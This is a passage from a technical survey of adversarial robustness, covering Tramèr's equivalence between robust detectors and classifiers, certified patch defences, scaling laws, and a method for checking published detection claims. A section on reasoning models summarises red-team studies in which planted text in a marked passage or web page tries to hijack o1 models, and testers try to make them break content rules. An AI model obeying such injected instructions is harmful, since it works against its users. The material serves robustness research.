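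Published results for certified classifiers therefore also give results for detectors at twice the radius. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined interval bounds with a tighter method based on linear approximations. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, they reported a verified error of 7.02 per cent, the share of test images for which certification failed. The classifier therefore yields a detector with a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent at radius 0.6. No classifier could come close to this at 0.6, because an attacker with a radius of only 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A detector can reject this grey image, but a classifier must give it a single label, so at best it is right on the most common digit, which makes up little more than a tenth of the images.

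This detector is also fast enough to use. Computing interval bounds takes about as long as running the network twice, and computing the tighter bounds of Zhang and colleagues takes time roughly proportional to the number of classes.

### Certified results on CIFAR-10

Tramèr compared the certified classifier of Zhang and colleagues with the certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021. The detector is a network with an extra class for rejection, trained and verified with an extended form of interval bound propagation. Tramèr lists its robust accuracy as 37 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, against 39 per cent for the classifier at 4/255. At twice those radii, the detector reaches 32 per cent and the classifier 33 per cent. He takes the close match as further evidence that, with the techniques of the time, robust detection was about as hard as robust classification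 at half the radius.

The detector implied by the classifier is practical if its certificates come from fast bounds, although Tramèr describes it as inefficient and counts efficiency as an advantage of the detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained. Its accuracy of 39 per cent at 8/255 comes from the classifier's certified accuracy, which already counts every failure of certification as an error. The trained detector does have higher clean accuracy at that radius, at 44.4 per cent against 39.

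The detector's robust accuracy may also be lower than it appears. Baharlouei and colleagues explain that this method counts an image as verified if the network gives every perturbed version either the true label or the reject class. A clean image that the network rejects can therefore count as a success. Robust risk with detection counts that rejection as an error, so 37 and 32 per cent are upper limits on robust accuracy by that measure.

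#### Several reject classes

Baharlouei and colleagues extended the method by giving the network several reject classes. The network rejects an input that falls into any of them, so it is still an ordinary detector and the limit from Theorem 4 still applies. The extra classes help because a single reject class may not capture every kind of adversarial input. In a one-dimensional example, real data cluster around 0 and adversarial data around −10 and 10. A simple linear network with one reject class can reject inputs on only one side and gets about 34 per cent of inputs wrong, while two reject classes bring the error below 10 per cent.

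An extra layer could merge a network's reject classes into one without changing any decision, but interval bounds get looser with every layer. In a test on 400 data points, the bounds verified 14 points through the reject classes of a two-layer network and failed on 13. For an equivalent three-layer network with one reject class, they verified 8 through rejection and failed on 21.

Adding more reject classes can hurt performance. Baharlouei and colleagues found that several classes can catch the same adversarial inputs while others go almost unused, which they call model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did best with four reject classes and did worse with ten than with one. After they added a penalty for underused reject classes to the training objective, performance stayed nearly constant between four and ten classes.

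The table compares their 2023 results for deeper networks with those of the earlier detector and detectors built from the classifier of Zhang and colleagues. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10. Some are given as "at most" because the published figure counts a clean image as verified even if the network rejects it.

| Radius | Detector | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
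| 8/255 | Built from the classifier of Zhang and colleagues at 4/255 | 39 | 39 |
| 8/255 | One reject class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 44.4 | at most 36.4 |
| 8/255 | Several reject classes, Baharlouei and colleagues, interval bounds | 43.3 | at most 38.6 |
| 8/255 | The same network, β-CROWN | 43.3 | at most 42.5 |
| 16/255 | Built from the classifier of Zhang and colleagues at 8/255 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
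| 16/255 | One reject class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 33.6 | at most 32.1 |
| 16/255 | Several reject classes, Baharlouei and colleagues, interval bounds | 33.8 | at most 33.8 |
| 16/255 | The same network, β-CROWN | 33.8 | at most 33.8 |

The difference between the two criteria shows at 16/255. Baharlouei and colleagues report a verified error of 62.81 per cent with β-CROWN, a slower but tighter verification method. This is lower than the network's 66.25 per cent error on clean images, so at least 3.4 per cent of clean images must count as verified even though the network rejects them. Robust accuracy with detection can't exceed clean accuracy, so it is at most 33.75 per cent, barely above the 33.1 per cent of a detector built from a classifier published in 2019.

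At 8/255, the network verified with β-CROWN may do better than the detector built from the classifier, with up to 42.5 per cent against 39. But the classifier's result predates β-CROWN, and tighter verification might raise it too.

#### The effect of computing time on certification

β-CROWN's gain at 8/255 comes entirely from more computation on a network that has already finished training. The method splits the possible inputs into cases according to whether uncertain units in the network are on or off, and with N such units there can be up to 2^N cases. With unlimited time, a defender could go further and certify any classifier by checking every point within the radius. For a CIFAR-10 image at 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine values, which makes about 10^2931 images to check.

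For this reason, Tramèr considers his reductions less meaningful for certified defences. The best classifier at 4/255 had 79 per cent accuracy under attack. If its true robust accuracy were close to that, an exhaustive check would certify nearly 79 per cent of images, about twice the share that Zhang and colleagues could certify. A certified detector with 60 per cent at 8/255 would therefore have implied only a slow certified classifier with 60 per cent at 4/255, which would not have been surprising. The certified results in 2021 matched more closely than the theorems required. Both systems relied on interval bounds, and the looseness of those bounds may explain part of the similarity.

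## Which kinds of perturbation the equivalence covers

Theorem 5, which Tramèr states for any metric, can fail where two inputs have no halfway point between them.

The smallest counterexample has two equally common inputs, a and b, at a distance of 1 from each other. Input a is in class A and input b is in class B. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust risk of 0 at radius 0.5, because an attacker with that radius cannot move either input. Theorem 5 would then give a detector with a robust risk of 0 at radius 1. But a and b are within that radius of each other and belong to different classes, so every detector fails on at least one of them, and its robust risk with detection is at least one half. Theorem 4 still holds, since it doesn't require a halfway point.

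### A form that needs no distance

A more general form of the equivalence avoids the problem. Let V(x) be the perturbation set of x, which contains x itself and everything the attacker can turn it into. Let U(x) contain every input whose perturbation set overlaps with that of x:

U(x) = { x′ : V(x) ∩ V(x′) ≠ ∅ }

An input x′ is in U(x) if the attacker could turn both x and x′ into the same altered input. A classifier robust to V then exists exactly when a detector robust to U exists.

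**From detector to classifier.** Let f be a detector robust to U. The new classifier receives x̂, searches the inputs the attacker could have turned into x̂ for one that f accepts, and outputs f's label for it. Suppose x̂ came from a clean input x with label y. The search covers x, which f accepts, so it always finds an accepted input. If it finds a different input x′, then x̂ is in both V(x) and V(x′), which puts x′ in U(x). Since f accepts x′ and is robust to U, f labels x′ as y.

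**From classifier to detector.** Let g be a classifier robust to V. The detector accepts an input x̂ only if g gives every point in V(x̂) the same label, and it outputs that label. For a clean input x with label y, g labels every point in V(x) as y, so the detector accepts x and outputs y. If an attacker replaces x with some x̂ in U(x), then V(x) and V(x̂) share a point, which g labels as y. If the detector accepts x̂, g gives every point in V(x̂) the same label, so the output is y.

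Both arguments work input by input, so they carry over to risks:

lowest R_adv-det^U(f) over all detectors f = lowest R_adv^V(g) over all classifiers g

The two problems are equally hard because the same pairs of clean inputs cause errors in both. Suppose two clean inputs of different classes have overlapping perturbation sets. A classifier's attacker can turn both into the same input, and a detector's attacker can turn one directly into the other, so each defence fails on one of them.

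Earlier work contains parts of this. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) defines the same enlarged set and uses it to state guarantees for classifiers that see the unlabelled test inputs before labelling them. It does not consider detectors. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) expresses Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction in terms of sets. It defines half of a perturbation set as a smaller set that gives the whole set when applied twice, so the definition already includes the halfway point that Tramèr's proof assumes.

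Both of Tramèr's theorems follow from the set form. Let V(x) be the ball of radius ε/2 around x. By the triangle inequality, U(x) lies inside the ball of radius ε, so a detector robust at ε is robust to U, which gives Theorem 4. If every pair of inputs has a halfway point, U(x) is the whole ball of radius ε, which gives Theorem 5. In the two-input example, V(x) and U(x) both contain only x, so a classifier robust at 0.5 yields a detector that withstands no attack.

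### Matching attackers

The table lists several attackers that a classifier might face, each with the attacker that makes detection equally hard.

| Attack on the classifier (V) | Attack on the detector (U) |
|---|---|
| An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change of up to r | An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change of up to 2r |
| Up to r changed words | Up to 2r changed words |
| Replacing any words with listed synonyms | Replacing any words with words that share a listed synonym |
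| Raising pixel values by up to r each | Raising or lowering pixel values by up to r each |
| One patch | Two patches |
| Any change inside one known region | The same |

Doubling the budget of a classifier's attacker does not always give the matching attacker for a detector. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the two classes lie at 0 and 1.5, and the attacker can only raise a number, by up to 1. The attacker can reach 0 to 1 from one class and 1.5 to 2.5 from the other. These ranges don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. An attacker who can raise numbers by up to 2 can turn 0 into 1.5, so no detector is robust for both classes. The matching attacker can raise or lower a number by up to 1, and a detector that accepts only 0 and 1.5 withstands it.

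Synonym swaps work similarly. If a list gives "fair" as a synonym of both "just" and "pale", an attacker can turn both "a just ruler" and "a pale ruler" into "a fair ruler". The matching detector must therefore withstand a direct swap of "just" for "pale", even though the two are not synonyms.

In the last row, U and V are the same, so the option to reject gives no advantage. The attacker can already change the contents of the region in any way, so a second change there adds nothing. The same is true of an attacker who can replace the whole input.

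### Whole-number distances

Some distances are always whole numbers, such as the number of words in which two texts of equal length differ. If two texts differ in four words, changing two of those words in one text to match the other gives a text two words away from each. If they differ in three words, any text in between is at least two words away from one of them.

Odd radii therefore round down when halved, so a detector robust to three changed words yields a classifier robust to one. In the other direction, a classifier robust to one changed word yields a detector robust to two, but not necessarily to three. For example, lengthening the codewords 000 and 111 to 0000 and 1111 lets the code detect three errors instead of two, but it still corrects only one. A detector robust to only one changed word does not guarantee any robustness in the classifier, since one half rounds down to zero.

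The same issue arises with digital images, because their colour values are whole numbers. For the ℓ∞ distance, an even number of steps causes no difficulty. If two images differ by at most 8 steps in every value, some storable image is within 4 steps of both, so the comparison between 8/255 and 4/255 is sound. But at 1/255, the matching classifier only has to label clean images correctly.

For the ℓ2 distance, a radius that is an even number of steps can also fail. Two images that differ by one step in each of four values are 2 steps apart, and no storable image is within 1 step of both. This problem does not arise if the classifier is also robust on fractional values between the storable ones. Interval bounds, for example, cover every value in the interval.

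### Adversarial patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change only the pixels in one small region, which can be anywhere in the image. Patch attacks model physical attacks such as a sticker on a road sign. Tramèr left open whether his result extends to patches, because the size of a patch is not a metric. Suppose an attacker alters a 32-pixel square in one corner of a 224-pixel image and then another in the opposite corner. Each change has size 32, but the smallest square that contains both is the entire image, so the combined change has size 224, which exceeds the 64 that the triangle inequality allows.

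The set form of the equivalence does not require a measure of perturbation size. Let V(x) contain every image that differs from x only inside one patch of a given shape. If x′ differs from x only inside two patches, copying the contents of one patch from x′ into x gives an image that is one patch away from both, so V(x) and V(x′) overlap. Conversely, if an image belongs to both sets, x and x′ can differ only inside two patches. With unlimited computing time, detecting changes to two patches is therefore exactly as hard as classifying correctly when one patch has been changed.

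Tramèr's theorems also apply to patches if the distance between two images is the smallest number of patches needed to cover all their differences. This distance is a metric, and it behaves like the number of changed words. Classifying correctly under k patches corresponds to detecting 2k patches, so a detector for a single patch implies no robustness for classifiers.

### Certified defences against patches

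Certified patch defences offer recovery, detection or both. A recovery defence provably returns the correct label for every patched version of an image, and a detection defence provably raises a warning if a patch would change the label. Minority Reports (McCoyd et al., 2020) is a detection defence, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) is a recovery defence, and ViP (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) offers both.

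Many of these defences cover parts of the image with masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scheme. The defender chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. To detect a patch, the defence applies each mask separately, labels each masked image, and rejects the input if any of these labels differs from the label of the unmasked image. Suppose the network labels the clean image and all its single-mask versions correctly. A mask that hides the patch produces the same picture from the attacked image as from the clean one, so the network still labels that picture correctly. If the patch has changed the label of the unmasked image, the two labels differ and the defence rejects the input.

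PatchCleanser uses a second mask to recover the correct label. If a masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, PatchCleanser applies every second mask to that version and accepts its label only if the label never changes. A wrong label cannot pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If no label passes, PatchCleanser keeps the unmasked image's label. The proof requires the network to classify every two-mask version of the clean image correctly.

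Detecting two patches also takes two masks, one to hide each patch. The network must then label the clean image and all its two-mask versions correctly, which is the same condition as for recovery from one patch. Whenever such a defence certifies recovery from one patch, it can also certify detection of two, as the set form predicts. Recovering from two patches takes four masks, as does detecting four.

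The table applies this to results that Zhou and colleagues report for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. The one-patch recovery figures are for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The two-patch figures come from the four-mask condition on the same type of network. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Patch size in pixels | Recovery from one patch, or detection of two | Recovery from two patches, or detection of four |
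|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 63.5 | 38.7 |
| 32 × 32 | 53.4 | 15.6 |

PatchCURE could not certify recovery from two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more for any image. It labels about 81 per cent of clean images correctly, but the detector built from it rejects every image that fails the two-mask check, so the detector's clean accuracy falls to 63.5 or 53.4 per cent.

The agreement between recovery and detection in this table is weaker evidence than the match Tramèr found on CIFAR-10 between certified classifiers and detectors, which were different systems trained by two groups. In this table, one check on one network certifies both properties, so the figures have to agree. They are also lower bounds, and the best possible detector of two patches could do much better than 63.5 per cent. The set form implies that a classifier could then do just as well against one patch, though it might be too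 slow to use.

#### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

In practice, a defender does not know whether an incoming image is clean. If a defence accepts only images whose labels it can certify, it becomes the kind of detector that the classifier-to-detector construction produces. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) mentions another route from recovery to detection, the CrossCert defence, which builds a detector from two recovery defences.

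Zhou and colleagues prove that if PatchCURE's check certifies a clean image, it can never certify a patched version of that image that fools the underlying network. They designed MRCert to certify some of these patched images too. To certify an image that already has one patch, a defence must account for a further patch, and therefore for images two patches away from the original. MRCert uses up to four masks for this. In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1 per cent of the patched images that fooled the network, and PatchCURE did so for none.

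This gain does not improve MRCert's robust risk with detection, because that measure does not count rejecting a patched image as an error. The gain matters to a user who needs an answer and cannot discard the image. It also takes considerable computation. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

#### Comparing detection and recovery at one patch

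For the same number of patches, certified accuracy should be higher for detection than for recovery, because detecting one patch requires correct labels only on single-mask versions. The set form does not predict that the two figures will be equal.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* certified recovery for 75.5 per cent of ImageNet images when a patch covers 2 per cent of the pixels, roughly a 32-pixel square, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser. CertMask applies only one round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide any given patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree, it chooses a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

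Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch, which does not guarantee that the recovered label is correct. Two clean images of different classes can differ only in two small regions that are far apart. A network can label every single-mask version of both correctly, because no single mask hides both differences. An image that combines one region from each is one patch away from both. The network gives it the first class under the six masks that hide one region, and the second class under the six that hide the other. Whatever rule the defence uses to combine these labels, its answer is wrong for one of the two originals. If CertMask's certification checks only single masks, its 75.5 per cent is a figure for detecting one patch and does not show an improvement on PatchCleanser's recovery.

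## Why the result matters although the classifier is too slow to run

One step makes the classifier in Theorem 4 slow. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier must either find a point within ε/2 that the detector accepts or establish that none exists. Many detectors compute a suspicion score s for each input and accept those that score at most t, so the classifier has to find an x′ with

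d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 and s(x′) ≤ t

If s were convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, a program could start at x̂ and step downhill to the lowest score in the region. If that score were above t, the region would have no accepted point. But the score of a deep neural network has many dips, and the program can get stuck in one above t even when the region has an accepted point elsewhere. In the worst case, the search has to check every image in the region, which contains about 10^2931 images for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255. Tramèr calls the search intractable and thinks an efficient version is implausible, at least with this approach.

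A faster search that sometimes failed could still be useful, because it can stop at any accepted point. Suppose the detector has a robust risk with detection of β, and an attacker can make the search fail on a share q of inputs. The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is then at most β + q. But an attacker who knows how the search works will look for perturbations that defeat it, so q may be large. The search could also end at an accepted point with the wrong label. Because that point is within ε of the original image, the experimenter would have found a successful attack on the detector.

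Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) presents a practical algorithm guided by Tramèr's results, but it combines rejection with transduction, in which the learner may use the unlabelled test inputs.

### Training data and computing time

Learning theorists measure a task's difficulty by its sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, and its computational complexity, the time the algorithm takes. The construction in Theorem 4 preserves sample complexity because it takes a finished detector and adds computation only at prediction time.

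For this reason, limits on data, but not on computing time, carry over from classifiers to detectors. Tramèr cites Garg and colleagues and Bubeck and colleagues, who built artificial distributions on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast robust detector for one of these distributions would imply only a slow robust classifier, which their results don't rule out.

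Error-correcting codes show that detection can be much faster than correction. In a linear code, the codewords are the strings that pass a fixed list of parity checks. For example, the code with codewords 000 and 111 requires the first bit to equal the second and the second to equal the third. A receiver detects errors by running the checks, which is fast even for long strings. But nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in an arbitrary linear code, and some encryption schemes depend on this. A fast robust detector might therefore exist for photographs even if every equally robust classifier at half the radius were slow.

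### The argument for scepticism

Tramèr's case for doubting strong detection claims does not need a fast classifier. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim of robust detection at radius ε implies an explicit classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2.
2. That classifier needs no more training data than the detector.
3. No known method turns extra computation, with the data held fixed, into a large gain in robustness.
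4. The detection claim therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built the classifier.

The classifier implied by Defence B would have a robust accuracy of 90 per cent at 4/255, whereas the best classifier known at the time had about 79 per cent. Either Defence B contains an unrecognised breakthrough in robust classification, or the claim made for it is wrong.

Theorem 4 proves the first two premises. The premise about computation is Tramèr's judgement about the state of research. He says he does not know whether slow robust classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, but he sees evidence that they may not be.

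The argument shows how much a true detection claim would overturn, but it cannot refute the claim. If Defence B worked, its detector combined with the search would turn computation into robustness, and the premise about computation would be false. Tramèr adds that many detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's internal features, and that other simple defences, such as denoising and compression, have failed. He thinks a simple statistical test is unlikely to produce a classifier with record robustness.

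### Evidence that data is the bottleneck

On the two-cloud distribution of Schmidt and colleagues, an algorithm with too few examples cannot learn a robust classifier however long it runs. Their experiments suggest that something similar happens with real images. They trained a wide residual network, a standard type of image classifier, adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on test images was about 87 per cent without an attack but only 47 per cent under attack, which was still the best published figure at the time. More computation on the same training objective could hardly have helped, because the network's error on the training images was already close to zero even under attack.

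They also trained networks on subsets of the training data of different sizes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on clean images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did, as one would expect if robustness takes more data.

When a model fits its training set perfectly, its training method can get nothing more from the images, but they may still contain more information about how to classify robustly. More data is not a reliable remedy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that enlarging the training set can raise or lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models on clean images.

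### More computation during training

Developers have since found a way to use computation to generate training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 300 million distinct synthetic images from generative models trained mainly on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 73.71 per cent, about three points above the previous record. A network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7 per cent.

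Taken literally, then, the premise about computation is too strong. With the same real images, more computation does produce more robust classifiers. But the gains are small for what they cost. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, the loss in their formulas is

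L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fits predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record classifier took a little over 10^21.

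These results also change which claims about detectors should surprise us. By Theorem 5, a classifier with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 yields a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, so a claim of about 74 per cent there should no longer be surprising. A claim of 90 per cent would imply a classifier at the predicted ceiling. Tramèr's comparison already allowed for some synthetic data, since his figure of 79 per cent comes from a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, whom Bartoldson and colleagues list among those who used synthetic images to improve adversarial training.

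On ImageNet, the largest gain came from scaling up data and computation together. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, an adversarially trained classifier with about a billion parameters. It was trained on about five billion examples and reached 71 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work. If someone claimed 71 per cent at 8/255 for a detector trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the claim would still be remarkable, because it would imply a classifier that matched AdvXL with far less data.

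Two other scaling results concern different problems. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters. But these attacks are random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so the trend does not describe the worst case within a radius. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to bring the success rate of a strong attack on text classifiers below 10 per cent. This computation grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size, more slowly than the computation for the original training. The same may not hold for images, but if it did, robustness would take less computation relative to the original training as models grew.

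### More computation at prediction time

The classifier in Theorem 4 does all its extra computation after training, when it receives an input. Tramèr argues that it is therefore presumably weaker than a classifier with unlimited training time, so the most relevant evidence comes from defences that also do extra computation on each input.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10 with attackers who knew the whole defence. Some of the defences adjust the input before classifying it, and others adjust the network. For each defence, the table gives the robust accuracy its developers reported, the robust accuracy measured in the new tests, and the robust accuracy of the underlying network alone. Accuracies are percentages at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or 2/255 in the row marked with an asterisk.

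| Running time compared with the network alone | What the defence adjusts | Reported | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Network | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| 4 times | Input | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| 8 times | Input | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| 40 times | Input | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| 46 times | Input | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| 59 times* | Network | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
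| 176 times | Input | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| 407 times | Input | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| 518 times | Input | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

None of the five networks that were already fairly robust improved, and four got worse. The largest gain, from 0 to 33.7 per cent, took 176 times the computation and still left the defence far behind ordinary adversarial training. The defences listed at 8 and 46 times the computation come closest to Tramèr's search, because they move the input towards an objective their designers specified by hand. But his search looks for a point that a robust detector accepts, and none of these defences had such a detector. The results therefore support the premise that computation alone does not produce much robustness, but they do not test his construction.

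Later methods often use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to clean an input before classification. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a best robust accuracy of 36.87 per cent in its ImageNet comparison of such methods under an ℓ∞ attack. That is about half of AdvXL's 71 per cent, although the two tests may differ in other respects. *TARO* (2026), another method of this kind, has no certified robustness, and evaluating it takes a lot of computation because strong attacks have to run the randomised cleaning process many times.

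Certified robustness is an exception. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and it can be used to prove that small changes to the image will not alter the result. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues improved these certificates by using a diffusion model to remove the noise, as Zaremba and colleagues describe. This does turn computation into provable robustness, which fits Tramèr's view that his reductions mean less for certified defences.

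#### Reasoning models

Zaremba and colleagues reported more encouraging results for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They varied how long the models reasoned, and did no adversarial training for the tasks. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. In another, the attacker hid instructions in a web page. As the model reasoned longer, the success rate of many of these attacks fell towards zero. Forty human testers needed an average of 22.6 attempts to make o1-preview break its content rules at the highest reasoning level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. More reasoning made little difference when an attacking program could freely rephrase requests for harmful information.

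These experiments hold the training data fixed while computation increases, but most have little in common with Tramèr's setting. The attacker can write almost anything in the marked passage, so the changes are not confined to a small radius. The model succeeds by following an instruction about which text to ignore, whereas a slightly altered photograph has no separate passage for it to ignore.

The closest match is a test on 200 photographs from the Attack-Bard collection, which its makers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell only from 46 to 39 per cent as a version of o1 with vision reasoned for longer. These figures understate the risk, because nobody had optimised the images against o1.

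McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust. They tested three related vision-language models on the same photographs, with and without written reasoning. The models chose each photograph's label from 30 options.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on clean images, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked images, without and with reasoning |
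|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5, 82.0 | 38.0, 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only, at 2/255 | 61.5, 71.0 | 56.0, 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder and later training, at 8/255 | 62.0, 72.5 | 62.0, 73.0 |

For the two robust models, reasoning added about as much accuracy on attacked images as on clean ones, so it seems to have made them better at the task in general. For LLaVA-v1.5, the gap between clean and attacked images widened from 31.5 to 37.5 points. Size did not make up for a lack of robustness. In a harder test with 1,000 options, the accuracy of a model with 90 billion parameters went from 27.0 to 27.5 per cent on attacked images.

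McDonald and colleagues also attacked the models directly, using their internal gradients and a very large radius of 64/255. As a simple way to add computation, they repeated, up to five times, an instruction to trust the text over the image. The average number of steps before the attack succeeded rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. More steps require more computation from the attacker, but robust risk depends on whether a damaging perturbation exists, not on how long it takes to find.

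The benefits of reasoning can also depend on hiding it from the attacker. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reproduced these benefits with smaller open models, but found that more reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so gains that rely on hidden reasoning would not count towards the robust accuracy of Tramèr's classifier.

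Theory does not rule out larger gains. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that computing after the input arrives can beat every fixed model, but only for specially constructed tasks with many valid answers.

For image classifiers and small perturbations, the premise about computation still holds in a narrower form, which is that nobody has shown that extra computation at prediction time makes the best trained classifiers much more robust. If a detection claim implies a classifier a few points above the record, more training or better synthetic data might produce that classifier. But a claim that implies a lead of 20 or 30 points is as surprising as Tramèr says.

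### The example of human vision

People recognise a panda despite perturbations that fool a network, which suggests that robust classifiers are possible. Someone could therefore object that we learn nothing new from Theorem 4, which derives a robust classifier from a detector.

The theorem shows more than that a robust classifier exists, which Tramèr agrees would be a weak conclusion on its own. Anyone with the detector could write the classifier as a short program, and it would need only the detector's training data. We have no such program for human vision, which develops from far more visual experience than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Human vision does suggest that robust classification of natural images need not be slow, and Tramèr uses it to argue that the artificial distributions on which robust learning is computationally hard are probably a poor guide to photographs.

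Human vision may also be less robust than the objection assumes. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best classifier. The viewers' average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. If they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be about 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the viewers gave the same wrong label. The study was small. Its attack targeted the network, so a perturbation designed to fool people could lower their accuracy further.

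Invalid images also affect the comparison between detectors and classifiers. The definitions of robust risk assume that the true label stays the same throughout the radius, but at 8/255 it changed for about 7 per cent of the test set. When a perturbation changes the true label, a classifier must still give the original label to count as robust, whereas a detector can reject the image without penalty.

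## Checking published detection claims against classification records

Theorem 4 lets us judge a detection claim at radius ε by the results of robust classifiers at ε/2, which researchers have tested for longer and more strictly. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best available at the time.

### Converting reported rates into robust accuracy

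Many papers on detection report error rates for an alarm instead of robust risk with detection. Tramèr converts these rates with the formula

R_adv-det^ε(f) ≤ FPR + FNR + R(g)

FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the false-negative rate, and R(g) is the clean risk of the classifier g to which the alarm belongs. The whole check has five steps:

1. Note the dataset, the training data, the distance and the radius ε of the claim.
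2. Take both alarm rates at the same threshold, under the strongest attack the paper reports, and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs.
3. Add the three rates and subtract the sum from 100 per cent. The paper implicitly claims at least this much robust accuracy with detection.
4. Find the most robust classifier known at ε/2 for the same dataset, distance and training data.
5. Compare the two accuracies. A detection claim passes if it is no higher than the classifier's accuracy.

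The sum usually overstates the risk, because it can count the same image more than once. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 clean images, and the alarm flags 8 clean images, including 3 of those 5. An attacker can perturb 10 of the 100 images so that the classifier mislabels them and the alarm misses them, but 4 of these were already mislabelled or flagged when clean. The sum gives 5 + 8 + 10 = 23 per cent, but only 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 per cent of the images count as errors.

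The false-negative rate can add to the overstatement, because researchers often measure it only on perturbed images that fool the classifier. If an attack fools the classifier on 60 per cent of images and the detector misses a tenth of those, the attacker succeeds on 6 per cent of all images, but the formula adds 10 percentage points. Both effects make the check lenient, since the paper's claim may be stronger than the converted figure.

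The formula limits the risk only if the false-negative rate is for the worst possible attack. Many papers test their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks that are not adapted to the detector. Tramèr treats these results as estimates of the worst case. The converted figure is therefore the robust accuracy a paper claims for its detector, and the actual figure may be far lower.

#### Papers that report only an AUC

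Some papers summarise an alarm by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of adversarial inputs it catches against the share of clean inputs it flags as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean input. It does not determine the error rates at any particular threshold, as two alarms with the same AUC of 0.95 show:

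- One alarm scores 95 per cent of adversarial inputs above every clean input and the other 5 per cent below every clean input. With a threshold just above the clean inputs, it has no false positives and misses 5 per cent of attacks. If the classifier's clean risk is 5 per cent, the formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 90 per cent.
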